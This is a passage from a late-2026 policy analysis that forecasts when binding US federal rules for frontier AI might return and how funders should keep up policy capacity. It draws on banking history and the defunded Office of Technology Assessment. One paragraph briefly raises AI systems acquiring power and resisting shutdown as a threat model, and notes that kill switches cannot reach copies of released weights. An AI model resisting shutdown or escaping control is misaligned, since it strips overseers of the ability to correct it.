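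Abiri rejects all of these assumptions. As evidence that a lead doesn't last, Abiri cites the performance gap between American and Chinese systems, which shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. But someone worried about China could reply that a thin lead makes every month more valuable. The claim that good rules don't hold back innovation draws largely on research into environmental regulation, as Abiri notes, and may not transfer to AI.

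Lori Trahan, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, offers more direct evidence in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026). She points out that California is still home to many of the top AI companies, although its law has applied since January. That is somewhat reassuring, but eleven months under a modest law isn't much of a test.

The public seems less persuaded by the race argument than the president is. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that slightly under half of adults said competing with China should be a high priority, while about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control. Donald Trump has cited China in resisting calls for a slowdown. The argument therefore lowers the estimate most while he can veto bills.

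The AI industry's money matters less than the history of banking suggests. Coffee's sine curve depends on a scattered public with nobody to organize it. But in the 2026 midterms, by Gage's count, groups campaigning for AI safety or against the industry spent $44.4 million, and groups on its side spent $27.9 million. The industry may do better once agencies start writing detailed rules, since few voters follow that process. Banks had their greatest success against Dodd-Frank's bonus limits at that stage.

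On balance, these features suggest that some federal statute will come sooner than the historical rate implies, but they give much less reason to expect strict duties early.

### Hazard rates and the pace of AI

If partial restoration counts as the end of a turn, about 35% of the turns in the tally lasted at least ten years, which matches a constant 10% chance of ending each year (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). If only full restoration counts, the annual chance is between 5% and 6%. An annual chance of 25% is well above anything in the tally, and would fit the view that the incidents and the midterms have transformed the politics of AI.

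| Hazard per year | Restored within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Time until restoration is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% | 13.5 years |
| 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% | 6.6 years |
| 25% | 58% | 76% | 94% | 2.4 years |

A gap of six or seven years is short by the standards of other fields. Thrift regulation returned seven to nine years after it was loosened, and historians still treat the loosening as a temporary mistake.

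AI may change too much in that time for the comparison to be very reassuring. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic doubled in a year. METR attributes much of this to AI speeding up the company's own development work. If the pace stayed at its new level without rising further, a gap of 6.6 years would bring as much progress as 13 years at the old pace, and a gap of 2.4 years would bring nearly five years' worth. The estimate covers only one company, and the pace could slow or speed up again.

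Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in 2026, gave a more alarming timescale. He wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, though he was reporting colleagues' fears and gave no probability. If the deadline is the end of 2030, a 10% annual hazard leaves a 66% chance (0.9⁴) that no binding federal duty returns in time, and a 25% hazard leaves 32%. Someone who expects slower progress could reasonably regard a ten-year gap as tolerable.

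The yearly chance of restoration won't be steady either. It should be highest around January 2027, when a new Congress meets, and January 2029, when a new president takes office. Suppose it is 30% in 2027, 5% in 2028 and 35% in 2029. The chance of restoration within the three years is then 57%, almost the same as with a steady 25% a year, but if Congress fails in 2027, the next good opportunity is in 2029.

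### What a later rule can't undo

A protection can be restored too late to stop some of the things it was meant to prevent. When Biden took office, he could stop Keystone XL because it was unfinished, but oil kept flowing through Dakota Access.

The clearest example in AI is a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Once a company publishes them, anyone can keep a copy and run it. If Congress required safety tests before release from January 2029, the law would cover new models, but people would still have every open model from 2027 and 2028. Mandatory shutdown powers have the same limit. The bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act, which Giella describes, would require the most powerful systems to have an off switch and would let three senior officials step in when a system is causing harm. Those powers could work on models running on a developer's own servers, but not on copies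 that other people control.

Governments can sometimes protect people from AI misuse without restricting the models themselves. Abiri expects frontier models to be able to guide small groups through making biological weapons, and lists checks on synthetic DNA orders among the safeguards that deregulation removes. A government can tighten those checks even after people have downloaded the models.

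Companies can remove AI agents they have deployed, but this becomes more expensive as more of the business depends on them. Proposals to restore Glass–Steagall after the bank mergers of 2008 faced the same problem. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman who has proposed national standards for tracking AI agents, says that nobody can see the ones now running in American networks or verify who built them. An agency enforcing a later rule would first have to find these agents.

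Staff are slow to replace as well. The government's testing center is small enough that Congress could multiply its budget in one year, which it could not do for the EPA. But finding people who can test frontier models would take longer, because AI companies want to hire them too.

Strict rules can also do lasting damage. If they stopped a country from building a technology for long enough, the skills needed to build it could fade, as they did in American nuclear construction.

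### What people expect

Some observers expect binding federal rules soon. The day after the midterms, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Congress would probably pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027, one that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models. With 56 senators, Democrats would need only four Republican votes to end debate. Hashim admits it is uncertain whether Trump would sign the bill, but thinks the midterm defeat and weaker opposition from AI companies could persuade him.

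Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act along similar lines. The new version would place independent evaluators inside the largest companies, require reports of near misses and let the government pause a model if its developer fails to control a catastrophic risk. Democrats may struggle to agree on a bill this strong, since Irwin and colleagues expect the party to fracture over AI because very different kinds of Democrats won.

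Others expect the president's veto to produce a milder law. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity*, Londono (2026) argues that because any bill has to survive a veto, Congress has a good opportunity to pass light-touch rules that address the main concerns. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, insists in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026) that a federal framework must override state laws. John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader in 2026, also wants a "light touch", but he told reporters that guardrails for frontier models made sense to him (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*).

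A mild law seems most likely before 2029, but Trump may veto even that. In September he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Before the midterms he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats won. Congress could avoid a veto by attaching AI rules to a bill he wants to sign, much as it made the internet tax ban permanent in a trade enforcement law.

Abiri and the AI Now Institute give reasons to expect that rules will stay weak. Both argued in 2025 that the argument about a race with China persists because it serves powerful interests. Abiri names companies that want to avoid accountability and politicians who prefer a simple story. This account explains 2025 well, but it doesn't explain why Trump then ordered a testing process, though it fits his decision to keep that process voluntary.

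Warnings like Coxon's pose the bluntest challenge to applying historical rates to AI. Coxon predicted superhuman systems that can hack anything and acquire real power, but didn't discuss regulatory history. In all four earlier fields, governments could still tighten the rules after serious failures. If an AI system could prevent that, the historical record would be a poor guide to the cases that matter most. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told NBC that AI systems can't yet seize computers and resist being shut down. As long as he is right, governments can still learn from accidents, and the historical comparison is useful.

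Few public forecasts explicitly use the historical record. Hashim's forecast is based on seats in Congress and Londono's on the veto. *The AI Deregulation Agenda Has Helped Create an AI Bubble* (Sinha, 2025) comes closest. It cites Michael Barr's observation that major deregulation came before the three worst American financial crises of the past century, and suggests that loose AI rules could hasten a crash in the same way. Like Dagher's study, it considers only deregulation that ended in a crash. When technology stocks did fall sharply in November 2026, Irwin and colleagues attributed the drop to fears that Democrats would slow the building of data centers.

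Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, came close to the historical rate. Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025) refers to a forecast of about a 35% chance that a federal law, regulation or executive order would mandate safety checks for AI models before January 20, 2029. That works out at about 12% a year. The forecast dates from August 2025, before Mythos, the break-ins and the midterms, so it is probably too low now. But in mid-2026, Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* still showed only a 21% chance of either one happening that year.

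### A forecast by instrument

A 10% hazard gives a 20% chance of restoration between December 2026 and the end of Trump's term, and a 25% hazard gives a 46% chance. The ranges below are these figures adjusted for the features discussed above. They are judgments, and another reader of the same evidence could reasonably put any of them ten points higher or lower.

| Outcome | By January 20, 2029 | By the end of 2031 | Would raise the estimate | Would lower it |
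|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal testing of some frontier models before release, voluntary or not, is operating | 80–90% | 75–90% | A permanent director and a larger budget for the testing center; published results | A leading developer refuses access without consequences |
| A federal statute places at least one safety duty on frontier developers | 40–60% | 65–85% | Sixty senators vote to advance a bill in 2027; Trump drops his objections | Congress adjourns for 2027 without a floor vote; Democrats split over state laws |
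| Frontier developers must complete a government-approved safety test before release | 15–30% | 35–55% | Serious harm from a model that such a test would have caught; developers keep supporting it once they see a draft | A statute that requires only reports and overrides the states |

Testing arrangements get the highest range because they already exist and cost the government little. They are also the easiest to abandon, so the range for 2031 extends slightly lower in case a new president drops them.

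The range for a statute is close to the 25% hazard because both parties have bills ready and developers want predictable rules. It would be higher without the veto, which Democrats could override only with Republican votes in both chambers.

Mandatory testing before release is much less likely in this period because it goes beyond what Biden required. Congress would have to agree on which models to cover, who tests them and what happens when a model fails. Passing a weak statute could also delay mandatory testing, because members could tell voters that they had dealt with AI, and attention might move elsewhere until the next serious accident.

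The first useful evidence should come by mid-February 2027, when the Super Intelligence Force is due to decide how the government should handle AI. A proposal for mandatory incident reports would suggest that Trump might sign a modest bill, and would raise the probability range for a statute by January 2029 by perhaps ten percentage points. Another voluntary accord would leave the range roughly unchanged. If neither chamber has voted on a bill by the end of 2027, the range should fall to about 20–35%, because Congress would then be heading into a presidential election year.

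## How should investment in policy capacity respond?

If Congress decides in 2027 or 2029 to regulate frontier AI, it will need bill text, working tests and people who can explain both. Policy capacity means having these ready, along with the institutions, data and coalitions that support them. It costs money every year, but governments make little use of it in most years, so funders may be tempted to cut it when politics turns against them and resume funding when the politics improve.

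### Why preparation comes first

In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon set out to explain why some proposals become policy while similar ones go nowhere. According to Signé's *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), Kingdon described three largely independent "streams". In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem the government should solve, perhaps after an accident. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals and work out which are practical. The politics stream consists of elections, changes in public mood and pressure from interest groups. A major change becomes possible when the three streams meet during a short policy window.

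Public attention can shift within days, but specialists may spend years criticizing and revising a proposal before politicians find it acceptable. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) conclude that most policy windows close before anyone uses them.

Preparation may also help open a policy window. Signé cites Thomas Birkland's finding that the effect of a disaster depends partly on whether organized groups are ready to mobilize. Later researchers added that a proposal needs a second window, in which its supporters win enough votes to pass it. The AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 stalled at about that point.

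The policy window may also open on a different subject from the one a group has prepared for. Signé describes a 2024 study which found that social media discussion of AI influenced Congress's agenda when the discussion was about the economy, but not when it was about ethics. A group with a draft law on model testing may have to attach it to a bill about jobs or electricity prices.

Critics find Kingdon's account too flexible to test, since anyone can call a moment a policy window once a law has passed. It is more useful for identifying what a reform needs than for predicting one.

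### An agency designed before the crash

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau began as a proposal in Elizabeth Warren's magazine essay *Unsafe at Any Rate*, published in the summer of 2007. Warren, then a law professor at Harvard, proposed a commission to screen financial products for safety. She pointed out that nobody could buy a toaster with a one-in-five chance of burning the house down, but people could easily refinance a home with a mortgage that gave them the same chance of losing it. Existing regulators mainly protected the banks' finances, and companies with no federal supervision issued 52% of subprime mortgages in 2005.

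Warren did not expect quick success. Bills against abusive mortgage lending kept failing in committee, and the financial industry had given $133 million to national political campaigns in five years.

Warren had already shared a working paper with a group at the Tobin Project, a nonpartisan research organization. The presidential candidate John Edwards put her idea for a financial product safety commission in his platform, according to Democracy's *A Proposal to Protect Your Wallet*. After the crash of September 2008, members of Congress introduced bills in both chambers in March 2009. That May, the Tobin Project's *Considering a Financial Product Safety Commission* (2009) published responses from five experts. The law professor Katherine Porter thought the Food and Drug Administration was a better model than the Consumer Product Safety Commission, because a loan that helps one family can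 ruin another. She wanted lenders to run trials of their products and give regulators the results.

Congress created the bureau in July 2010, three years after the essay and less than two years after the crash. Unlike the agency Warren had proposed, it had a single director instead of a commission and was part of the Federal Reserve. The early work had given lawmakers a detailed case for a separate agency and people who could defend and revise it.

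One success can't show how much preparation usually helps. Democrats controlled Congress and the presidency after a terrible crash, and would probably have passed some consumer protection anyway. Without the proposal, though, they might well have given the job to the bank regulators that had neglected it.

### An office that Congress never reopened

Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 because members had to rely on the executive branch for technical advice. Over 23 years the office produced about 750 studies. A new Republican majority defunded the office in 1995, when it had about 190 positions and a $22 million budget. A plan to move most of the office into the Congressional Research Service for $15 million failed.

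Critics had a case. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* records complaints that reports often took 18 months or more and sometimes arrived after Congress had decided. Some members thought other agencies did the same work. Republicans also suspected bias, especially in reports that doubted Ronald Reagan's planned missile defense. A board with equal numbers from each party oversaw the office, but Democrats had controlled the House for as long as the office had existed, so Republicans had little reason to feel it was theirs.

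Congress never repealed the law that created the office. To reopen it, members would only have to fund it and appoint its two boards, but they have repeatedly failed to do so.

| Year | Attempt to revive the office | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Bill for $20 million a year, with 87 cosponsors | Died in committee |
| 2003 | Similar bill, with 65 cosponsors | Died in committee |
| 2007 | Senate energy bill with $25 million a year for the office | Died in committee |
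| 2011, 2014 | House amendments for $2.5 million | Rejected |
| 2016 | House amendment for $2.5 million | Rejected, 179 to 223 |
| 2017, 2018 | Two more House amendments | Rejected |
| 2019 | $6 million in the House spending bill | Left out of the final law |

In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for $6 million, according to Capitol Hill Citizen (2025). That is roughly a quarter of the old budget, before adjusting for inflation, whereas supporters had earlier asked for about the full amount. The technology policy researcher Zach Graves estimates that a modern equivalent would cost about $100 million a year, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*.

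The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, became a partial substitute. It began in 2002 with a $500,000 pilot project on using fingerprints and similar data at the border. By April 2020 it had published 16 technology assessments, fewer than one a year. In 2019 it set up a science and technology team of 49 people, which has since grown to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing".

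The substitute, GAO's team, is not secure either. Its authority for this work comes from reports attached to spending bills, and the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) proposes making the team permanent by law. In 2025 House appropriators backed cutting GAO's budget nearly in half, while Roll Call's *Appropriators advance Legislative Branch bill without GAO cuts* (2025) reported that their Senate counterparts wanted to keep it at $811.9 million. GAO's head warned that the House plan would end all technical assistance, according to the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*. That cut did not go through, but a House committee has since approved a 25% cut for fiscal 2027, Roll Call reports.

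Germany kept its equivalent office, which published a study of generative AI for parliament about six months after ChatGPT's release. The American office might not have been as quick, given its record. But after 1995, Congress took 24 years to build a replacement, and it had only 49 people.

### How politics drives out experts

Officials who know how to write and enforce rules are policy capacity too, and some of them leave when a new president takes office. Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016), in *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government*, studied the records of 3.5 million civilian employees outside the Defense Department from 1988 to 2011. About 8% of senior career executives left in an average year. In a new president's first year, the rate was 1.6 percentage points higher, or about 110 extra departures. Over a president's first three years, political factors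 raised senior turnover by an estimated 30.9% in some agencies, mainly those whose mission clashed with the president's views. Elections had little effect on turnover at lower levels.

Spenkuch, Teso and Xu's *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* found no political cycles in the career civil service between 1997 and 2019. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because 110 executives are a tiny share of the workforce. Ordinary changes of president apparently left most expertise in place. But neither study covers 2025, when the EPA lost about a quarter of its staff in eight months.

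Officials who stay may also stop learning. Gailmard and Patty (2007) built a mathematical model of why civil servants become experts. Knowledge of one agency's work is worth little to other employers, so officials benefit from learning it only if they stay and influence policy. Suppose a difficult skill takes three years to become useful. An official with a 5% chance of losing the job each year has an 86% chance of still being there, but with a 30% annual risk, the chance is only 34%.

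In the model, influence over policy motivates only officials who care about policy, so those who become experts tend to have strong views. A new president may then distrust the most knowledgeable people in an agency and take away their influence, which gives them less reason to stay or keep learning.

Survey evidence fits this account. Richardson found that federal executives who saw their agency as politicized were more likely to leave and less likely to do things that build expertise. Executives who disagreed with their political bosses were also more likely to see politicization, so disagreement may explain part of the result. Moynihan's *What research tells us about politicization and state capacity* draws a similar lesson from the Post Office, which performed better under civil service rules because fewer employees left, especially in election years.

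Private funders can keep some knowledge available by hiring people who leave government, but they can't give those people the legal power to inspect a company or see its confidential test results.

### When is a standing team worth its cost?

Suppose a policy team costs c a year. Let h be the chance that a policy window opens in a given year, d the amount by which the team raises the chance of a good outcome if one does, and B the value of that outcome. The team is worth keeping if

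h × d × B > c.

If h is 0.15 and d is 0.05, a year of funding gives a 0.75% chance (0.15 × 0.05) of changing the result, so B must exceed about 133 times c (1 ÷ 0.0075). A team costing $2 million a year is worth keeping if the good outcome is worth more than about $267 million. The table shows the minimum ratio of B to c under other assumptions.

| Yearly chance of a window | Team adds 1 percentage point | Team adds 5 percentage points |
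|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,000 | 400 |
| 15% | 667 | 133 |
| 25% | 400 | 80 |

The hardest number to estimate is d, because a successful campaign always has many contributors. d is also smaller where other groups would do the same work. B should include only the difference from what would have happened anyway. Freitas-Groff's referendum data suggest that the effect of winning a policy can last for decades, especially if the subject attracts little attention, whereas charities have often assumed that a win brings the policy forward by about five years. In AI, however, changes in the technology may make a rule obsolete long before anyone repeals it.

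When the stakes are very large, almost any team is worth its cost. By the earlier rough estimate, delay in closing failed thrifts cost $80 billion. A $2 million team with a 15% yearly chance of a window would have been worth keeping if it improved the odds of preventing that loss by 0.017 percentage points. At that scale, a funder should instead ask whether the same money would do more elsewhere.

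The rule also assumes that the team already exists. Suppose a new team needs two years to recruit people, draft a bill and earn the trust of congressional staff, but the window stays open for only one. A funder who starts hiring on the day the window opens gets nothing from it, however large B is, because d is zero until the window has closed. A bigger budget might speed up recruitment but would do much less to help the team earn trust faster.

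Build time also makes it harder to justify starting a team than keeping one. Over ten years, a new team costs 10c but is useful for only eight years, so B has to exceed about 167 times c (10 ÷ [8 × 0.0075]). If B is 150 times c, a funder should keep an existing team but not start a new one. Closing the existing team would be a mistake, and rebuilding it afterward wouldn't be worth the cost.

Applying the rule one year at a time can lead to that mistake. Suppose the chance of a window is 30% in 2027, 5% in 2028 and 35% in 2029, the uneven chances used earlier for AI. With d at 0.05 and B at 200 times c, the team seems not to be worth its cost in 2028, when B would have to exceed 400 times c. Closing it at the end of 2027 would save 2c by the end of 2029 but give up expected benefits of 4c, most of them in 2029, when a replacement team would still be learning the job.

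### Choices for AI safety funders

Several programs put technical expertise into government in 2025 and 2026. According to Transformer, the Horizon Fellowship places technology specialists in Congress and federal agencies, and TechCongress places technologists in members' offices. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, trains mid-career staff through its Conservative AI Policy Fellowship. Samuel Hammond, the foundation's chief economist, says that technical talent is especially scarce on the right. Some critics object that fellowships often have links to the tech industry, and Kosar asks why Congress doesn't simply hire technical experts itself.

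Funders also paid for technical work. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a leading funder of AI safety since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited applications for about $40 million in technical research grants. This is poor evidence of a retreat from policy after Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's AI order shortly before, because a program of this size takes months to plan. A lot of new money also went into the 2026 midterms. Campaign spending can help create an opportunity to pass legislation, but it doesn't get the legislation drafted.

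Holding policy spending steady is the simplest of a funder's four main options after a deregulatory turn, and the events of 2026 support it. A funder who closed a team in January 2025 and began rebuilding it when Anthropic announced Mythos would still have been rebuilding at the midterms. But steady funding can protect groups that are no longer useful, so funders should still replace weak teams.

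Raising spending in a downturn makes it easier to hire experienced officials, because they are looking for work. It also allows for the roughly two years needed to build a team, since one that has to be ready in January 2029 should start by about January 2027. But the downturn may not end. At least a third of the turns in the earlier tally lasted ten years, and a funder who doubles spending every time politics gets worse could run out of money before conditions improve. Extra spending therefore needs a time limit set in advance, such as two presidential terms.

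Shifting funding to state policy work makes sense while federal legislation is blocked. Transformer reports that state legislators introduced 1,346 AI bills in the first half of 2026. But Congress could override any that become law, as it did with state taxes on internet access. Congress can't override other countries' laws, and Europe already has a binding AI law that policy work could improve. However, expertise in EU policy is of limited use in Washington, and a foreign government can't easily make an American company change a model it doesn't sell in that country.

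The case for technical alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, is that a useful result stays useful whoever is president. Lawmakers also need it, because a mandatory safety test does little good if models can pass it while remaining dangerous. But companies may ignore a safety method that is expensive or slow unless a law requires it. They also have their own reasons to fund alignment research, but much less reason to fund independent advice on how to regulate them.

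The spending rule helps compare the last option with the others. With h at 0.15 and d at 0.05, a policy team has a 0.75% chance each year of bringing about its outcome. If a technical team costs the same and aims at something equally valuable, the money should move to it only if its yearly chance of success is higher. Reasonable people disagree about that chance by a factor of ten or more, which is a good reason not to put all the money into either team.

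For most funders in December 2026, the best choice is probably to keep experienced federal teams at full strength and add some new hires. Only the existing teams can do much for the Congress that meets in January 2027, but people hired now should be ready for the next president. State policy work deserves a larger share of funding than it had in 2024, mainly because it has produced the only binding American rules so far. A funder who expects transformative AI before 2029 has less reason to build new policy teams and more reason to pay for work that is useful within a year.

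### What keeps its value when the government changes

People are the most adaptable form of capacity. Someone who understands both model testing and congressional procedure can advise a Republican committee one year and a state agency the next, or help a company comply with a new law.

Measurement also lasts well through political swings, particularly outside government. The federal testing center stopped publishing its findings on AI safety in 2026, but the White House cannot stop an independent group from publishing its own. Long records, which supporters of the broadband privacy rule lacked, are valuable because nobody can go back and measure how the public used a model three years ago.

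Draft laws keep part of their value. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft framework of nearly 270 pages for governing frontier models. After the House changed hands, Trahan could use it as the starting point for a stronger bill. But drafts go out of date. A bill written in 2023 might have relied on a computing threshold that no longer identifies the most dangerous models, or on judges deferring to the agency that enforced it.

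Ties to both parties take a long time to build and are easy to neglect while one's allies are in power. The Office of Technology Assessment had a board balanced between the parties, but it still lost its funding within a year of a change in control of Congress. Some Republicans defended it, but not enough to save it.

Other investments depend heavily on one administration. Access to a particular White House adviser can end suddenly, and expertise in carrying out an executive order can lose its value if the next president revokes the order. These investments may still be worth making, since the 2026 testing process came from the White House. But a funder should expect them to produce benefits within the current term and shouldn't count them as preparation for the next one.

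### Backlash and bad rules

More policy capacity could make things worse. A more forceful campaign for regulation might have provoked the industry's billionaires into giving even more to Trump. Passing laws also carries a risk. If narrowly passed laws tend to last, badly written ones will too, and a weak federal law that overrides the states could block better rules for decades.

Freitas-Groff found only slight signs of backlash in the referendum data, but looked only at later changes to the same policy. This offers some reassurance about repeal, but doesn't show whether a campaign for AI rules makes other reforms harder.

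The spending rule can include these risks. Let r be the chance that the team makes the outcome worse when a window opens, and H the harm if it does. The test becomes h × (d × B − r × H) > c. Suppose H equals B. If r is 0.02, B must exceed about 222 times c, instead of 133 times. If r is higher than d, the team isn't worth funding at any cost.

Funders can lower r by paying for analysis as well as advocacy. An analyst whose job depends on passing a bill has little reason to point out its flaws, but one who is free to oppose it may prevent a bad law. Stopping bad rules during a policy window is as useful as promoting good ones. The Office of Technology Assessment took a similar approach by setting out options for Congress, though it was still accused of bias.

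How a law is written also affects how much damage its mistakes can do. Warren complained that the lending laws of the 1970s specified everything down to the size of the type and missed most of the risky features that lenders added later, "trapping the regulations like a fly in amber." The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau avoided that problem because Congress let it write and revise its own rules. The same freedom allowed hostile directors to stop most of its work in 2018 and 2025. A law on frontier AI could take a middle course by requiring developers to pass a safety test and letting an agency design and update the test. Congress would then have to make sure the agency kept enough experts to do so.
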